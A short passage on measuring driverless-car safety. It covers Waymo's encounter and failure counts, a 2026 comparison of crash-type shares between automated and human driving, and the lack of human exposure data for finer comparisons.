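Waymo appears to have counts of encounters and failures for at least some situations, because its criteria refer to success rates per encounter and to exposure in its analysis of encounters with pedestrians and cyclists. It could publish, for a few object types, how many its cars met and how many they mishandled.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types in driverless cars with the mix in human driving, without using mileage, across every company that reports to NHTSA. A type that makes up a larger share of a company's crashes than of human crashes deserves attention. But the comparison cannot show whether the share is larger because the company handles that type badly or because it has nearly eliminated the other types.

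Data on human drivers are scarcer still. Waymo says the usual obstacle to a finer comparison is the lack of information about human driving exposure. The mileage figures it relies on are annual averages that don't distinguish day from night. Nobody counts how often people drive up to a chained entrance or a flooded road. A company that published its failure rate on chains could not show that it did better than human drivers, but it could compare each release with the one before.
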